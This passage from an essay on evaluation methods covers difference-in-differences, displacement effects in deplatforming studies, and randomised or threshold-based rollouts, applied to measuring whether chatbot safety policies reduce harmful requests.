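In 2009, the economist David Lee published a way to bound the policy's effect on people who would have stayed anyway. The analyst first removes the 200 heaviest users from the comparison group, then puts them back and removes the 200 lightest. If the heaviest sent three requests each and the lightest sent none, the remaining 800 average 0.35 requests in the first case and 1.10 in the second. The effect is therefore between −0.50 and +0.25. This assumes that the two groups were as alike as if the developer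 had assigned users to them at random, and that the policy never causes anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

### Moves within the service

Difference-in-differences overstates the reduction in harmful requests when users move from the treated group to the comparison group. Suppose two regions each have a million conversations a month, and their numbers of harmful requests would have stayed the same without a new policy. The policy starts in one region, where 100 harmful requests disappear. Of these, 40 stop and 60 move to the other region. The method subtracts the other region's rise of 60 from the treated region's fall of 100 and estimates a reduction of 160, although the total fell by only 40.

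| Harmful requests per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Comparison region | 250 | 310 | +60 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −160 |
| Both regions together | 650 | 610 | −40 |

The estimate counts the 60 requests that moved twice, once as a fall in the treated region and once as a rise in the comparison region. If S requests stop and M move, difference-in-differences gives −(S + 2M). The effect on the treated region is −(S + M), and the total reduction is only S. In this example, the estimate is four times the total reduction.

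If the developer can follow accounts across regions, it can assign every request to the region where the account was based before anyone knew about the policy. Requests from users originally in the treated region then fall from 400 to 360, requests from users originally in the other region stay at 250, and the estimate is −40. If it can't follow accounts, the developer can add the two regions' requests together and compare the total with a third region that is hard to reach from the first.

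A larger comparison group reduces the double counting when the outcome is a rate. If the comparison region had ten million conversations, the 60 extra requests would raise its flag rate by 0.6 per 100,000 instead of 6, and the estimate would be −10.6 instead of −16. That is close to the effect on the treated region (−10) but still far from the total effect (−4).

Second accounts cause a similar problem inside a single region. Suppose new accounts in the treated region normally send 20 harmful requests a month and send 70 after a round of bans. Up to 50 of the requests that the bans seemed to stop may have moved to new accounts. Payment details or device records can link some of these accounts to their owners, but they also link family members who share a computer.

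### Moves to other sites

Some research panels record what users do across different companies' products, which a developer's own log does not. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from paid volunteers whose computers or phones recorded the sites they visited. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline on 11 January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it, and returned on 25 February.

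The study compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites. The shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. It raised the chance of a visit to another fringe site by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. The net change across all fringe sites was small and not statistically significant.

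This design avoids the double counting because it follows people. A Parler user who moved to Gab, another fringe network, stayed in the treated group. But the baseline was December 2020, so the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January fell between the two periods. If the attack increased Parler users' interest in fringe sites more than other people's, that increase could have hidden a real reduction. The study also counted visits, which are a weak measure of how much hateful material people read or wrote.

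#### The deepfake forums

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

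Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured weekly activity on three other forums until the end of September. For each category likely to contain deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from other pornographic categories on the same site and ran a permutation test. A rank of 1 means the deepfake category departed most from its predicted level, relative to the prediction's error beforehand.

| Site and category | Outcome | Average weekly gap from prediction | Rank |
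|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

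Activity was therefore at or above the predicted level everywhere except in celebrity posts on Website B. That shortfall was not statistically significant and may reflect users choosing different tags. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites.

The data are good evidence against a large fall in activity on these forums, but weaker evidence of displacement. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the start date to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, activity departed from the prediction much more sharply. Users may have anticipated the American law, or something else may have started the rise. On 4chan, an outage from 14 to 25 April makes the days before the vote hard to use, and with only ten categories, even the top rank gives a p-value of 0.10.

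The increase is also too large for former MrDeepfakes users to explain most of it, unless that site had become much busier by the end. An earlier count found about 49,000 posts on MrDeepfakes, which operated for roughly seven years, so it averaged around 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. Better and cheaper AI image tools could have increased deepfake posts over the same months without affecting the other categories. The synthetic control would then have predicted too little activity even without the law or the closure.

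### Bans after which harmful activity fell

Other bans reduced activity even when researchers included activity on the sites users moved to. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites when Reddit restricted or banned them. The study used the date as the running variable and left out 15 days on either side of the move. Daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels compared with the average before the move.

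Posts per active user rose by 31% and 123%, but this may be because the most active members were the most likely to move. Among people who kept the same username on both sites, typical activity fell by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

The same data appear to show mean reversion. Among matched r/The_Donald users, the 25% who had posted most before the ban fell to about a quarter of their earlier activity, while the 25% who had posted least roughly doubled theirs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues find the fall reassuring because it suggests the ban did not inflame the most dedicated users, but some of it would probably have happened without a ban.

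After r/The_Donald moved to its new site, the toxic share of posts about the community's usual targets rose by 42%. If the toxic share of all posts rose as much, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third, because the total number of posts fell to 45% of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). For r/Incels, the change in toxicity was not significant. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found much more toxic language on Voat, a less moderated site, than in the banned Reddit communities whose members had moved there. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists several other cases in which banned users became more active or more toxic elsewhere.

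Measures not tied to a single platform can capture some of these moves. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, using people banned later as the comparison group. After a year, the bans had reduced Google searches for the influencers by 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43%. Bans often follow scandals that have already drawn attention to the influencer, so mean reversion could explain part of the drop.

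In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, two researchers at Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The rollout rule was more favourable here because the timing depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on what the organisation's followers were doing. Followers had seen an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, and the removals reduced this by nearly half an item. Followers also saw less hateful content from people other than the removed members. The closest followers saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but less within two months. With only six removals, the precision of these estimates is hard to judge, and Facebook's data do not show what followers read on other sites.

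These bans may have worked partly because a community that moves loses much of its audience and attracts fewer newcomers. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot needs no audience and can open a rival product in seconds. In that respect, a refused chatbot user is more like a Parler user, who could go to other fringe sites, than a member of a Reddit community that had to build a new site.

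## Checks against randomised experiments, and better rollouts

A usage log can't show how far an estimate is from the truth, but a randomised experiment can. Researchers can therefore test a method on an intervention that already has an experiment, by estimating the effect again without the randomisation. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, set out the usual steps of such a within-study comparison:

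1. Run a randomised trial.
2. Keep the treated group and set the control group aside.
3. Find another comparison, such as people outside the trial or the treated group's own earlier trend.
4. Estimate the effect both ways.
5. Compare the two estimates.

They suggest treating a gap between the estimates as important if a programme with an effect as large as the gap would count as a success. If the gap is that large but could be due to chance, the comparison had too little data. Suppose an experiment estimated the effect of the invented service's policy as −4 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations, and difference-in-differences estimated it as −7. The gap of 3 would be large enough to matter, but with a million conversations per group per month its standard error would be about 3.5, so the comparison could not show whether the gap was more than chance.

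### The job-training test

The best-known comparison uses an American job-training programme from the 1970s that randomly chose its trainees. Ghanem and colleagues compared the 185 trainees with 15,992 people outside the trial, using 1975 earnings as the baseline and 1978 earnings as the outcome.

| Method | Effect on yearly earnings, dollars | Standard error | Gap from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
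| Randomised experiment | 1,794 | 671 | |
| Difference-in-differences | 3,621 | 610 | +1,827 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for personal characteristics | 2,436 | 653 | +642 |

Plain difference-in-differences gave an estimate of the programme's benefit that was twice the experiment's. Adjusting for age, education, marriage and ethnicity removed about two thirds of the error, and the remaining error is no larger than the experiment's standard error.

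Earlier trends showed no sign of a problem, since the trainees' earnings rose by only 198 dollars relative to the comparison group between 1974 and 1975, with a standard error of 280 dollars. The difference in levels was a much better clue, because the trainees earned 12,119 dollars less than the comparison group in 1975.

The formula for mean reversion turns that gap into a predicted error. Ghanem and colleagues estimate that 60% to 70% of the gap would have lasted three years, and that the trainees' new shocks before the programme were 2,049 dollars worse than the comparison group's. If the later shocks differed by the same amount, plain difference-in-differences should be too high by roughly 1,600 to 2,800 dollars. The actual error was 1,827 dollars. For the adjusted estimate, the same calculation gives an error of 400 to 1,300 dollars, and the actual error was 642 dollars. A developer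 with a few months of logs could make this calculation without an experiment, although one success does not show that it usually works.

### Comparisons on platform logs

Two large studies have used data from technology companies to test whether adjusting for users' characteristics can replace randomisation. Neither tested difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. They set each control group aside and compared people who saw the advertisement with eligible people who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including recent behaviour, with two methods: matching people who were equally likely to see the advertisement, and a newer machine-learning method. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the advertisement raised an outcome.

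| Outcome | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the machine-learning estimates differed significantly from the experiment in about three quarters of cases. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs a separate auction each time it decides who sees an advertisement, and platforms typically do not keep all the information used in it. An AI developer that discards its rollout rule likewise lacks a full record of what determined who received the safety change.

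The errors tended to be smaller when few people would have bought the product without the advertisement. The reason for this does not apply to harmful requests, although they are also rare. An advertisement adds purchases, so if almost nobody would have bought without it, nearly every purchase is an effect of the advertisement. A refusal policy removes requests that would otherwise have happened, so the reduction cannot be larger than the request rate without the policy. When that rate is low, the reduction is small too, and a small error can obscure it.

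The second study uses a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random set of devices in December 2022, while owners of other devices could switch it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover the experimental result from the devices whose owners had chosen for themselves. All five methods they tried worked for a general measure of performance. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, they estimated a fall of 54% when the true fall was 43%.

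That second outcome is the closer parallel to harmful requests. The devices' recorded characteristics explained almost none of its variation, and a service probably can't predict from age or country which few users will ask for something harmful. The estimate also passed a standard check on whether an unmeasured factor could have produced the whole effect. It passed because the effect was large, and the check did not reveal that the size was wrong. A developer does have one advantage, because a log with account identifiers contains each user's past requests, while the Windows data contained no earlier values of the outcome.

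### Reviews of the two designs

Reviews that pool many within-study comparisons are more favourable to regression discontinuity. In *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018) found an average error below 0.01 standard deviations across 15 comparisons. After they used the full set of studies to reduce the noise in each one, every estimate was within 0.07 standard deviations of the experimental result.

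Waddington, Villar and Valentine (2022), in *Can Non-Randomised Studies of Interventions Provide Unbiased Effect Estimates?*, reviewed studies of social programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Regression discontinuity removed 94% of the bias in a simple comparison, based on 173 estimates from four studies. Difference-in-differences removed 56%, but that figure comes from two estimates in one study of migrants from Tonga, so it is very weak evidence about the method in general. *Within study comparisons and risk of bias in international development* describes an older review of 12 job-training studies, which found that several kinds of non-randomised methods rarely matched the experimental results and were often far off.

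The results for interrupted time series depend on whether there is a comparison group. In *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, Coopersmith, Cook and colleagues (2022) found average errors between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations in 12 studies that had a comparison group. All but one of the individual errors were below 0.10.

Without a comparison group, the method can fail completely. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in its public health insurance programme, and comparing winners with losers showed that insurance substantially increased visits to emergency departments. Baicker and Svoronos then left out the losers and compared the winners only with their earlier trend, as a developer would after releasing a policy to everyone on one day. This produced an estimate of a large fall in visits, and the usual corrections did not change that.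 They also describe a more favourable test of nine healthcare interventions, in which a single series agreed with the randomised trial eight times and adding a comparison group brought the ninth into agreement. But that test counted two results as agreeing whenever their confidence intervals overlapped, and noisy estimates have wide intervals that overlap easily.

There are two reasons to discount the good results. In a 2018 blog post named after the review by Chaplin and colleagues, *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Andrew Gelman argues that the review shows the method working in settings where it made sense to use it. It shows little about settings where the assumptions fail. As Waddington and colleagues point out, researchers also usually know the experiment's result before they try to reproduce it, and may keep adjusting their method until they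 get close. One team guarded against this by covering the published results with sticky notes until it had finished its own analysis.

#### From standard deviations to harmful requests

Even a very small average error in these reviews may be too large for a flag rate. Whether a conversation contains a harmful request is a yes-or-no outcome, and at a rate of 40 per 100,000 its standard deviation is about 0.02, or 2,000 per 100,000. An error of 0.01 standard deviations would be 20 per 100,000, nearly three times the size of the estimated effect of −7. The real error may be far smaller, but we can't establish that from the reviews.

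They are more useful for users near a blocking threshold, where harmful requests are common. If the number of later requests per user has a standard deviation of 1.5, an error of 0.01 standard deviations is 0.015 requests, a tenth of the estimated effect of −0.15. So among the designs considered here, comparing flag rates between two regions has little support and regression discontinuity at a classifier threshold has the most, as long as users can't reword their requests to get under the cutoff.

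### Randomising the order of waves

A developer that has to release a policy gradually can choose the order at random. The gap between the groups before the release is then zero on average, and the developer can't have favoured regions where it expected a surge. This removes the bias from mean reversion and foresight.

Randomising the rollout order balances early and late regions only on average, so with few regions a single draw can still put those with the highest flag rates first. To prevent this, the developer can rank eight regions by flag rate, pair neighbours in the ranking, and toss a coin in each pair to decide which goes first. However, pairing raises the smallest p-value that a permutation test can produce. Four coin tosses allow only 16 possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.06. Drawing any four of the eight regions to go first allows 70 assignments and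 a p-value as low as 0.014.

Randomising accounts is usually better if the service can run both versions of the policy at once, as most gradual releases require. A random number sets each account's place in the queue, so the treated and waiting accounts differ only by chance. The analyst can then compare their flag rates in the month after the change without subtracting an earlier month's rates. Suppose the treated accounts have 30 flags per 100,000 conversations and the waiting accounts have 37, with a million conversations in each group. The difference is −7, with a standard error of √(300 + 370)/10 = 2.6, compared with 3.4 for the two-region estimate, and a 95% confidence interval from −12.1 to −1.9. Local events also affect both groups alike, so they no longer add uncertainty that would remain even with more data.

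Spillover can still happen when the rollout order is random. People in the same region can share tricks for getting round the policy, and a refused user may have a second account that the change hasn't reached yet. There is less spillover between whole regions, so the choice depends on which problem the developer expects to be worse. If engineers need to try the change on a small group first, they can pick that group freely and leave it out of the analysis.

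### A short holdout

Once every account has the policy, nobody can measure whether the effect lasts. A holdout is a small random group that stays on the old policy for a fixed time after the rollout ends. It makes sense only for less serious categories, such as spam.

Suppose a service has 20 million conversations a month and withholds the safety change from 5% of accounts, which produce a million conversations. The rate of spam requests is 60 per 100,000 conversations in the holdout and 50 elsewhere. The estimated effect is −10 per 100,000, with a standard error of 2.5 that comes almost entirely from the holdout because it is smaller. Keeping the holdout for a month leads to about 100 extra spam requests, which the developer can weigh against the information gained.

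A smaller service with 2 million conversations a month would need to run the holdout for ten months to get the same precision. Large companies have this problem too. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes a month-long test of a search ranking with 13.2 million users, and notes that rare outcomes and small effects often require large samples and long tests. For the rarest harmful requests, an acceptably small holdout may include too few conversations to be informative.

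### Randomising near a threshold

A developer that blocks messages at a score of 0.9 does not know that 0.9 is better than 0.88 or 0.92. It can randomly choose which messages to block between 0.88 and 0.92, while always blocking above that range and never blocking below it. Researchers call this a tie-breaker design.

The coin toss has to be made once per user, not once per message. If every message had an even chance of getting through, a user who sent the same request up to three times would succeed 87.5% of the time. If each user's toss is permanent, resending doesn't help. In effect, half the users have a cutoff of 0.88 and the other half have a cutoff of 0.92.

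This fixes several weaknesses of the ordinary design. The analyst no longer has to choose a bandwidth or fit straight lines to a curve. If the analyst compares everyone in the two randomised groups, users' rewording of their requests counts as part of the cutoff's effect instead of biasing the estimate. The estimate also covers a range of scores, though still not the most dangerous messages at 0.99.

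Randomising the cutoff across users also reduces protection only slightly. The invented service would let through only about 1,000 of the 50,000 messages it blocks each month, and it would block some messages scoring between 0.88 and 0.90 that it used to allow. The developer can also do its own within-study comparison by running the ordinary regression discontinuity among users with one of the cutoffs and checking how close the result is to the randomised estimate.

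#### Using the model's own randomness

Kireyev's study of refusals relied on the fact that a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes making better use of this randomness by saving, alongside what each user saw, an alternative the algorithm could have shown and the probability of each. The paper proves that these records can identify an effect even when unmeasured factors influence both users' preferences and which pair of options came up.

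A chat service could do this by generating a second reply to some prompts and storing it unsent. The useful cases would be those in which one reply is a refusal and the other is an answer. The study would not change the reply any user receives, so nobody would lose any protection. Like Kireyev's method, though, this approach would work only for prompts that the model sometimes refuses.

### Records and plans made in advance

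Some repairs need no randomisation at all, only records that the developer makes at the time.

| Record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Policy version applied to each message, and the date each account received it | Treated users in the comparison group, and wrong start dates |
| Score, cutoff and action at the moment of decision | Users on the wrong side of the cutoff |
| Every other change to models, prices or marketing, with its date and who received it | Crediting the policy with another change's effect |
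| Score from a frozen classifier | A change in detection that looks like a change in requests |
| Reason for the rollout order, with any exceptions | Mean reversion that nobody knows to correct |

The last of these is the easiest to lose, and no amount of data will recover it.

The developer should also write down the analysis plan before seeing the results. The same four flag rates gave a reduction of 19% under one assumption about trends and 15% under another, and the analyst can choose the baseline month, the comparison group, the weights and the bandwidth too. If a policy has no effect, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

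Choosing the comparison region after seeing the data can badly bias the estimate. Suppose local events give each of ten possible regions' monthly changes a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000. An analyst who picks the region that makes the policy look best will exaggerate the reduction by about 4.6 per 100,000 on average. Naming the region in a plan beforehand prevents this. The plan can still change after an unexpected event, such as an outage, if the report states the change and gives the results with and without it.

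### Delaying a protection

The ethical objection to experiments on refusals also applies to these randomised rollouts, because they leave some people without a protection for a while. A person targeted by a fraudster who uses a chatbot never agreed to be in a study and will never learn that one was running.

The usual reply is that a staged release delays the protection for someone anyway. If half the regions must wait a month for technical reasons, choosing them by lottery doesn't increase the number that wait. It may even be the fairest way to choose. Oregon used a lottery to allocate insurance because the 90,000 people on its waiting list far outnumbered the places available, and researchers then used that lottery as an experiment.

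This reply fails if the developer could protect everyone today. Many safeguards run on the company's own servers, and a team that can switch one on everywhere in an hour has no engineering reason to take a month. The reply also fails for a holdout, which exists only to measure the effect. Delaying protection for the sake of measurement needs its own justification, and 100 extra spam requests are much easier to justify than one extra request for help with a violent attack.

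The reply is also weaker when the developer knows which regions have the highest risk. Suppose a policy prevents a quarter of harmful requests, and two regions with a million conversations a month each have rates of 40 and 25 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations. Starting with the worse region prevents 100 requests in the first month, while a random order prevents about 81 on average. A developer might accept preventing 19 fewer spam requests to get a trustworthy estimate, but it should not accept that for threats to life. It can instead start with the highest-risk regions, leave them out of the comparison and randomise the order of the rest.

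Not knowing whether a policy works can also cause harm. A refusal policy might block someone who is asking how to escape an abuser, or push determined users to a less careful rival service. A company that wrongly believes its safeguard works may put off building a better one. These are good reasons to measure a policy whose benefit is in real doubt, but they don't justify delaying an urgent fix.

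### What outsiders would need

Outside researchers can rarely run these tests themselves. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a platform can change its live system directly in an experiment, for example by adding warning labels to randomly chosen posts. Independent researchers have to use public features, can observe less, and may come into conflict with the platform's rules. They can send a chatbot test prompts and count its refusals, but this measures the chatbot's replies, not what users ask for.

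Outsiders can check a developer's estimate if they have the right information. To repeat the arithmetic, they need weekly counts of conversations and flagged requests for each group, before and after the change. To judge whether the comparison was fair, they need the rollout rule, a dated list of other changes, and an analysis plan that the company published or filed with a third party before the rollout. They also need the classifier's error rates in each group and period. Most of this is a few pages of totals that don't reveal anyone's conversations, although very small groups would have to be merged.

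The labels used to calculate those error rates are harder to check because somebody has to read private messages. An auditor working inside the company could relabel a random sample of messages without seeing which group each came from, then publish only the level of agreement with the original labels. The auditor could also run the planned analysis on the full log.

OpenAI's planned safety report could supply some of this. Constantin reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. Like counts of banned accounts, referrals depend on detection and company policy as well as user behaviour, so a later rise or fall would not show whether the October limits worked. Weekly flag rates for each age group, with the date on which each group received the limits, would be far more informative. A reporting rule that required only totals would have the same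 weakness as the referral count.

Outsiders can check a randomised rollout more easily than any other kind. Before the next national lottery draw, the company could publish a numbered list of its regions and a formula that turns the draw into a rollout order. Anyone could then confirm that the company had not chosen which region went first, though they would still have to trust the company's counts of harmful requests.
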